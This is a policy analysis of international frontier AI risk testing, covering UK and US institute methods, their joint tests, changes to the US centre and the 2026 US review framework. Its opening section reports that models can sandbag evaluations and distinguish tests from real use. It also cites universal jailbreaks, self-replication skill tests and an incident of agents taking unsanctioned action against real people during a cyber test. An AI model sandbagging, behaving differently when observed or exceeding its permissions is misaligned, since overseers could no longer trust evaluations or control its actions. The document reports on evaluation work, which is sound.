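# Fragmented AI policy and the prospects for common international testing of frontier AI

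## What frontier AI risk testing is and what a common approach would require

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, most of them American, build them. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes that test these models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. Since 2024, the institutes have tried to do part of that work together. The two best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025).

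National AI policies have meanwhile diverged, and the United States changed administration in January 2025. Whether common testing can last under those conditions depends a good deal on what "common" means. Two governments can test the same model but measure it differently, or measure it the same way but respond differently to the results.

### What the testers look for

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from doing something. Government testers concentrate on abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

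Help with cyberattacks is the easiest of these to measure. Engineers and intruders use the same skill to find software flaws, so testers measure the skill, not the user's intentions. UK AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one task at the level of a practitioner with ten years of experience.

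Biological and chemical weapons risks are harder to test, because nobody can let a model help build a real weapon to see whether it works. Testers instead use harmless stand-in tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol or working out why an experiment failed. These tasks are useful only if they measure abilities that matter for the real danger. AISI described its approach in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing. It starts from a specific pathway to harm, asks which abilities would matter along it, and has subject experts check that the stand-in task captures them.

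Loss of control is the risk that an AI system might act against its developers' and users' wishes in ways people cannot reverse. AISI tests models for the component skills. To copy itself across the internet, for instance, a model would need to buy computing power from a cloud provider and pass a financial service's identity checks. On 11 tasks of this kind, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The tasks were simplified, and AISI had at that point seen no model try to replicate unprompted. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* for 2026, however, include an incident in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test.

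### How the tests work

The cheapest kind of test is the automated capability test, in which software grades a model's answers to a long list of questions. AISI's chemistry and biology sets each have more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with doctorates in the field score between 38% and 48%. A second AI model marks the answers against an expert's rubric, and AISI checks its marks against human scores. These tests cover a lot quickly, but they don't closely resemble real use, and AISI advises against making strong claims based on them alone.

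An agent test gives the model tools and a goal. The testing software sends the model a description of the task and a record of everything it has tried so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action, which the software carries out on an isolated virtual computer before returning the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the goal is to find a short piece of text inside a target system, so scoring only requires checking whether the agent found it. A cyber range links many such flags across a simulated network. In 2025, most models got little further than the first flags of AISI's range. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step attack simulations.

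Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past a developer's protections. Testers pose as attackers and search for jailbreaks, inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many malicious requests, in every system it had tested, so the useful measure is how much effort a jailbreak takes. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

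Human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, come closest to measuring what a policymaker wants to know. In one AISI study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These studies are slow and need careful design, so AISI cannot run one for every ability. They also help evaluators decide what score on a cheap automated test should cause concern.

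All of these results depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Two weeks of concentrated effort on the software around one leading model raised its score on AISI's cyber development tasks by nearly ten percentage points, with no change to the model. The number of attempts matters even more. Testers often report "pass@N", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N tries. Suppose a model solves a task one time in ten and the tries are independent. Its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 10% and 65% for the same model on the same task, because one allowed a single try and the other allowed ten.

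A model might also deliberately underperform on a test. AISI confirmed that models can do this when told to, subtly enough to make detection difficult. According to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the International AI Safety Report adds that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently.

### One test from start to finish

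In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access. On 29 August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agreement set up a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the institute. That autumn Anthropic gave both institutes access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a limited period.

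Much of the work in a test like this happens before anyone touches the model. AISI writes its methods, scoring rules and even a draft report in advance, and gives the company and the exercise code names. It does this because testing takes time. Even its lightest, fully automated tier takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and the heaviest, with expert attackers and perhaps an uplift study, takes several weeks.

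US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then named, described four steps inside the access window. Staff first ran trial versions on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that had held the model back. They then corrected the prompts and environments, ran the full tests, and reviewed and wrote up the results, finding a few more bugs during the review. Keeping the development tasks separate from the final ones matters because a tester who tunes a set-up on the tasks used for scoring will overrate the model.

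The tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the model on 22 October, and published a report on 19 November. In the report, they declined to say whether the model was safe to release. They had measured a few abilities over a short period, at far less cost than a human doing the same tasks, and they expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model than they had. Neither institute had the power to hold the model back. The British trade association techUK (2024) wrote that AISI is not a regulator and meant its results as early warnings. In December the institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarises.

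### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The institutes that ran these tests were barely a year old. Both governments had announced them around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) quotes the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, arguing at the summit that companies should not "mark their own homework". On the second day, ten countries, the EU and the leading developers backed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments accepted a role in making sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after deployment. They planned to share outcomes where they could do so securely, and to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before,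 but Rappler reported that it was absent from the testing session and did not join the statement on testing.

The same ten countries and the EU met again, partly by video, at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they pledged to promote "complementarity and interoperability" in their technical methods, which is much weaker than promising to use the same methods. They also said they aimed to form a network.

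That network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed in December 2025, first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was a member although it had not signed in Seoul, while Germany and Italy had signed but were not members. The American hosts hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance", according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*.

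The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work in its mission statement: research, common best practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members were also very unequal. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, put typical budgets at around $10 million a year and AISI's at about £50 million. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff, while Kenya and Australia had not yet said clearly whether they would create an institute.

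### Four things "a common approach" can mean

A common approach to testing could mean shared access to models, shared methods, shared thresholds and consequences, or mutual recognition of results. Governments can have some of these without the rest. Much confusion comes from treating progress on one as progress on all of them.

Shared access means that testers from more than one country can examine the same model, preferably before release. The terms of access matter as much as permission. AISI wants a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards and train the model further, regular talks with the developer's own testers, and enough time. In 2024 this access depended on voluntary agreements between individual companies and institutes. Ten institutes could therefore agree on every task and threshold and still have no unreleased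 model to test. The Network didn't have to negotiate access for its first joint exercise because it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Sharing methods means using the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring, or at least knowing enough about the differences to convert one result into another. In the Claude test, the American and British institutes shared access to the model but largely lacked shared methods. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the Americans used 40 public cyber challenges and found the new model slightly behind the best comparison model, at 32.5% against 35%, a gap of one challenge. The British used 47, most of them private, and found it ahead on apprentice-level tasks, at 36% against 29%. The institutes warned that small differences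 might be noise, and these may well be. But even with far more tasks, the two sets of figures would not have measured the same thing. AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, which makes it harder to develop shared methods.

A threshold is the level of capability, or of computing power used in training, at which a rule or safeguard begins to apply. Shared thresholds and consequences would mean that governments agree on that level and on what must happen when a model reaches it. Better measurement cannot produce that agreement, since how much risk is too much is a political judgement. CSIS also found that the members' powers differed, with only the EU's representative, its AI Office, having a regulatory role. It was not very concerned about this, because it thought governments could share a way of measuring and still set their own thresholds,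 as they do with cars and aircraft. That seems right for products a government can keep out, but it is less convincing for open-weight models, because a strict country has little hope of keeping out a file that anyone can copy. Governments that agree on thresholds would also need to agree on methods. Two governments might both set the threshold at "serious help to a novice" and reach opposite verdicts because one used a question set and the other an uplift study.

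Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test instead of repeating it. The attraction is lower cost. CSIS warned that proving a product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions is often prohibitively expensive. Recognition could also make up for missing access, because if nine governments trust a tenth's tests, only the tenth needs the model. The other nine could accept its score and still set their own thresholds. But they would need confidence in the tester's competence and independence, and they would need to see enough of its work to judge. Even close partners that use the same methods can lack this. AISI did not publish its biology findings on Claude, and a government that cannot read a result can hardly rely on it. Law and politics can also be obstacles. At Bletchley, governments were careful to preserve each country's responsibility for protecting its own citizens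 from models in use there, whoever had tested them. In San Francisco, the ten members said they might share results from their domestic tests but did not promise to accept one another's.

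## What happened to the US testing institute after January 2025

All the joint testing described so far took place while Joe Biden was US president. When Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the American side consisted of a small institute about a year old, voluntary agreements with two companies, a memorandum with the UK, and the chair of a network that had met once. Most of this still exists in some form, though his administration wants different things from it.

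| | End of 2024 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision; no statute | The same; a House committee has backed a bill |
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), previously CAISI |
| Mandate | AI safety science, testing and guidelines | National security testing, voluntary standards, US interests abroad |
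| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly, first director | No permanent director |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | $10 million |
| Agreements with developers | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Place in the Network | Chair | Member, with the UK as coordinator |
| Work with the UK | Memorandum; two joint pre-deployment tests | A further joint exercise in 2026; AI part of a wider technology deal stalled |

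### An institute without a law of its own

Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office. The order had used a Cold War law on defence production to make developers report to the government on the training and safety testing of their largest models, and that duty ended with it. The institute carried on because the Commerce Department, rather than the order, had created it inside NIST and could keep it going. The institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so they could continue too.

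The same arrangement also let a Commerce Secretary rename or redirect the institute without asking Congress. Some members of Congress want to change that. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to write the centre into law with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum, then withdrew it because he could not yet say exactly what the centre would need.

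Trump's later measures are no more secure. Executive Order 14409, which covers models with strong cyber capabilities, is as easy for a president to revoke as Biden's order was. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary.

### From "safety" to "standards and innovation"

The administration's first international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, gave little reason to expect that the institute would last. Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The United States then declined to sign the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries, including China, supported. The UK also declined, saying that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

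These refusals did little direct harm to common testing, because the statement included no plan for it. They also showed that British and American thinking was moving in a similar direction. Within days, the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and crime, not on bias or free speech.

The US renamed its institute CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI's new tasks were still mostly about national security. It was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity,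 biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was to help industry develop voluntary standards, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and check adversaries' systems for backdoors and covert foreign influence. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help secure US "dominance" of international AI standards.

Much of this had already featured in the institute's voluntary test of Claude in 2024. The examples of demonstrable risk did not include loss of control, which AISI also tests for, although the words "such as" meant the list was not exhaustive. The task of resisting foreign regulation was a bigger change, because it gave a scientific body a role in trade policy directed at governments that include its partners. Every other member of the Network is a foreign government or, in the EU's case, a union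 of them, and some regulate American AI companies or may want to.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, assess adversaries' systems, and publish research on how far Chinese models follow Communist Party positions. It also asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. The administration thus kept the testing of dangerous capabilities but dropped part of the wider agenda around it.

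By October 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This change seems to have mattered much less than the one before. The tasks listed on NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence.

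### Three directors, then none

The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its mandate. Elizabeth Kelly, director since February 2024, left a few weeks after Trump took office. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns and forced him out within days. The Washington Post reported that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official described his appointment as interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the centre while still running the agency, and in early November the centre still had no permanent leader.

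The White House has meanwhile become more directly involved with the centre. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

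Critics told the agency they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expected the move to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but the critics' concern matters more to other governments, because a foreign regulator deciding whether to rely on an American test will want to know that the testers were free to report a bad result.

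The centre has also become harder to judge from outside. The Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had started asking in August why its public reports on AI systems had ceased. By early December, however, NIST was listing new guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring uplift that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. These documents are about method, though, and the model assessment featured on the centre's page in late November was of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June.

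The centre's funding has not grown with its workload. Congress gave it $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, FedScoop reported. The Associated Press put that at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources", and described how hard it is to recruit testers whom private companies would pay far more. A body with these constraints can run automated tests on many models, but it is harder for it to run uplift studies or have experts spend weeks attacking a model's safeguards. It also relies heavily on what developers are willing to provide.

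### More companies, more tests

Developers have been willing to give CAISI considerable access to their models. The August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place after the change of president, and the government later renegotiated both. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

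That is a large number for a body of this size, though it is hard to know how much testing it represents. It includes assessments made both before and after release, and NIST did not break it down or give results. A morning's run of automated questions and a month of expert testing could each count as one evaluation. Even so, the institute clearly kept testing after the two reports on Claude and o1 that it published with its British counterpart in late 2024.

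The terms look good for testers. NIST wrote that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which AISI also asks for. Testing can take place in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. These arrangements give CAISI access to knowledge about weapons and cyber operations that a civilian standards agency lacks, but they also mean that foreign partners may not be able to see some of the resulting work.

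NIST said the renegotiated agreements reflected Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed. One stated purpose was to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". The agreements are still voluntary, and the companies can presumably leave them freely.

CAISI's work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI systems, is a smaller example of continuity. They announced a research partnership in February 2025, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. Its first product, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026 under the centre's third name. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on chemistry that could serve ordinary or harmful ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were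 right about half the time, and the best scored near 67%. In most scenarios, models answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dual-use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, which fits the June 2025 mandate and would have fitted the old institute's work equally well.

### The Network gets a new name and a new coordinator

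CAISI could have done all this testing without partners, so its conduct in the Network is better evidence of whether the administration wanted them. The United States took no part in the third joint testing exercise but stayed in the Network. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

At that meeting, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. All ten members stayed, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

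Dropping "safety" from the network's name probably helped to keep the United States in. An administration that had renamed its own safety institute would have found it awkward to belong to a network of safety institutes, whereas measurement is NIST's traditional work. The new name also described what the members could realistically do together, since they had never agreed on what a government should do about a dangerous model.

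Two months later the members published a list of practices and open questions for automated evaluations. Britain and America described the work differently. UK AISI wrote that shared ways to understand AI systems would build trust and support their adoption. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI's participation was meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and for evaluation methods based on "gold-standard measurement science". NIST also said that the members' preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests.

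The language about American interests is easy to overinterpret. Every government pursues its interests in international bodies, and the Biden administration also hoped that American institutions would shape how the world tests AI. NIST's statement also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, which suggests that the United States does not intend to abandon it. If American interests consist of getting other countries to use a sound American method, those countries may benefit too. The members met again in Seoul in 2026, with the United States still among them, and completed their first guide to best practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide builds most notably on NIST's guidance.

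The difficulty comes when scientific and commercial interests diverge. For example, the members might find that a good test needs long access to an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and European regulators might want to require such access. CAISI's evaluators might well agree that the test needs it, but under their mandate they would still have to oppose the requirement if the administration considered it burdensome. So far the Network has avoided this kind of conflict by producing non-binding advice.

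### Britain and the technology deal

Neither government seems to have formally ended the April 2024 memorandum on joint testing between the US and the UK, its closest partner, and practical cooperation has continued. NIST lists a joint exercise by AISI and CAISI in 2026. Microsoft signed agreements with both institutes in May 2026, and ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that the company also hoped to share testing methods through the Network.

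The UK and US governments tried to make this relationship part of a broader agreement, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which they signed during Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. The deal covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), its AI part included joint research, joint development of standards, and exports of American data centres and models. Companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal.

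The deal, which was not legally binding, lasted three months before the United States suspended it in December. Kratsios said that Britain would have to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume. The American complaints were about matters such as food and industrial rules, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Cooperation on AI had become leverage in a dispute about other things, and nobody appears to have objected to the testing of AI models.

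The US and UK cautiously restarted work on their tech deal in February 2026, beginning with civil nuclear power and a summit on fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The AI and quantum parts were stalled, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). In October, Kirkwood still called the revival partial, with Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules unresolved. By then, some of the companies had abandoned their investment pledges.

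The institutes' cooperation therefore held up better than the political agreement above it, probably because it cost little, was useful to both sides and was obscure enough to stay out of the trade talks. It has limits, however. The Trump administration at one point asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, though it had withdrawn the request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Defence cooperation has also been growing. A partnership between the British defence ministry and the Pentagon will work on AI for protecting infrastructure and on military systems that can operate together, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The partnership does not go through the testing institutes, so it is no substitute for them.

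### Survival or a narrower purpose?

Commentators disagreed almost immediately about what the June 2025 renaming meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed it as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw it as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards innovation, speed and global competition. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) described a centre that would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

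MacKenzie's view has held up well as a prediction about testing. CAISI now has agreements with five developers, up from two, has carried out dozens of evaluations, and still works with AISI. Its narrower mandate has harmed this work less than one might expect, because the two institutes' joint testing already centred on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Governments with very different politics also find it easiest to agree on these risks.

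Carvao's view fits the rest of the record better. The old institute could only advise, so it contributed to public accountability mainly by publishing its findings, and publication is the part of its work that has weakened most. A government that wants to know how an American model performed may now have to ask CAISI privately, or test the model itself if the developer and the administration allow it.

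The centre's aims narrowed, but its testing programme grew. The narrowing need not be permanent, since the administration's attitude has shifted more than once in under two years and a future administration could restore the older aims as easily as Lutnick changed them. But little prevents a president from closing the centre, which survived the change of administration in 2025 because the new one found a use for it.

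## How the United States reviews frontier models now and what a new president could undo

CAISI's voluntary agreements are no longer the only way for the US government to see a model before release. In June 2026, President Trump told the security agencies to build a second route through the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency. In September, six companies promised him to set up their own checks. Congress did not have to vote on either step, and the president who takes office in January 2029 could drop both without a vote.

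### The executive order, clause by clause

The Trump administration revoked Biden's AI order on its first day, but decided to write its own rules for reviewing models after developers built some that could find and exploit serious software flaws. Anthropic first released one of these, Mythos, to a small group of organisations in April 2026, and OpenAI then announced GPT-5.5-Cyber. Officials worried about cyberattacks argued for months with those worried about regulation. Early drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It allows up to 30 days.

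Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the review process, which begins with a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency had 60 days to develop the test and set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".

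The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the cyber agency and other defence officials. Read literally, the order's wording refers to where the threshold lies, but the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both treat it as covering decisions on individual models too. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had a consulting role in designing the process, but the director need not consult it about the determination. The order does not mention CAISI.

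The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period therefore ends when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Going by UK AISI's testing times, 30 days is enough for serious work if the government has the staff. The clause does not limit the government to cyber tests once it has access, although the terms it agrees with developers might.

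The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together, but the order includes no criteria for choosing them. The aim is for operators of banks, power grids and other critical systems to use the model to find and fix their own security flaws before attackers have an equally capable one.

The section rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Formally, then, a developer can decline at every stage, and passing the threshold creates no legal duty.

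### A secret threshold for one kind of danger

A benchmark that other governments cannot see is of little use as a common standard. A foreign government that learns only that the NSA considers a model "covered" cannot convert that into a result on its own scale. Cooley contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

Some of the secrecy makes sense. UK AISI also keeps many of its tasks private, and publishing them could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. But a government can keep its tests secret and still publish its threshold, as De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. American export rules have worked that way for decades. They included public limits on such things as the length of encryption keys, so companies could tell whether they were within them, while the government's methods of assessment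 stayed classified.

This is a good precedent, though it would be harder to follow for AI. A product's specification states its key length, but cyber capability has no natural unit, and a model's score depends heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation. A public threshold would probably have to describe a task, such as completing a certain kind of simulated attack without human help, and specify the tools and number of tries allowed. Defining such a threshold would be useful work for the Network, but the order does not direct American officials to do it.

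Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside validation. It proposes using research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision to the agencies. This would give Americans more reason to trust the results, but it would help foreign governments much less, since the assessors' reports would presumably also be classified.

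The United States could share the benchmark with its closest intelligence partners. Three of the Network's other nine members (Australia, Canada and the UK) belong to the Five Eyes alliance, through which the NSA already exchanges secrets. The other six would still lack access. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers may hesitate to submit a model to an American spy agency and that their own governments may object, which could split the American AI industry from those of other countries.

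The restriction to cyber capabilities matters as much as the secrecy. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus, but was mediocre at hacking, would not meet the threshold. CAISI can still test such a model under its own agreements, which cover biological and chemical risks, but the 30-day window and the staged release to trusted partners depend on cyber ability alone. This choice is awkward for the Network because cyber is the easiest of the major risks to measure, and so probably the easiest to agree on a common test for, but the United States has classified the standard it uses to measure it.

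### How far the government has carried it out

Officials restricted releases before they had finished the rules. On 12 June the Commerce Department used an export-control power against Anthropic, which led the company to suspend two models for almost three weeks. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed, but in a statement quoted by The National (2026) it called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

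The order is voluntary, but these episodes show how hard the government can press companies to comply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model without approval (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). A competitor had just lost two models within ninety minutes of receiving a government directive. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the emerging system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

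The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it has not published the text. The best account of its contents is in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people who had attended or heard about briefings for companies. They described a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either. "National security risks" could include biology, but the benchmark required by the order measures only cyber skills. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Testing a model at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will get, but leaves less time to fix any problems the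 testers find.

Open-weight models are outside the framework. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a lobbyist who said the framework was never the right tool for leading Chinese open models, since their developers don't need Washington's goodwill. Other governments can download open-weight models and test them without permission, so the American framework covers the models they most need help accessing. In August, nobody outside the process could tell whether a foreign government might qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment and the UK did not respond, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

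Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government has never specified a statutory basis for the review. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found. Protect Democracy posted the government's letter and list of the records online, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises them. Bot Mutiny is a small outlet, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

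The list includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. It also includes 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners they had cleared for early access to a covered model. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government approves them. The approvals began five weeks before the date on the framework.

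So the trusted-partner part of the order was operating by the autumn. Much less is known about the testing. The list does not show which models the NSA has assessed, how long the government had them or what it found. The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", although a White House official reportedly described the framework in August as unclassified.

### The Accord and its auditors

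Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. It contains four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix them if they don't. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the whole process and receive reports from both the internal team and the external assessor.

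The Accord covers more kinds of risk than the executive order, but it gives the government no part in the tests. Its signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which have no agreement with CAISI, but not Microsoft, which is one of the five developers that do.

The third layer is the most promising for common standards but also the least settled. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six firms with different methods. The auditors mainly check whether a company's controls work, which is useful but won't show another government how capable the model is. Evaluators also told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that they work without uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest.

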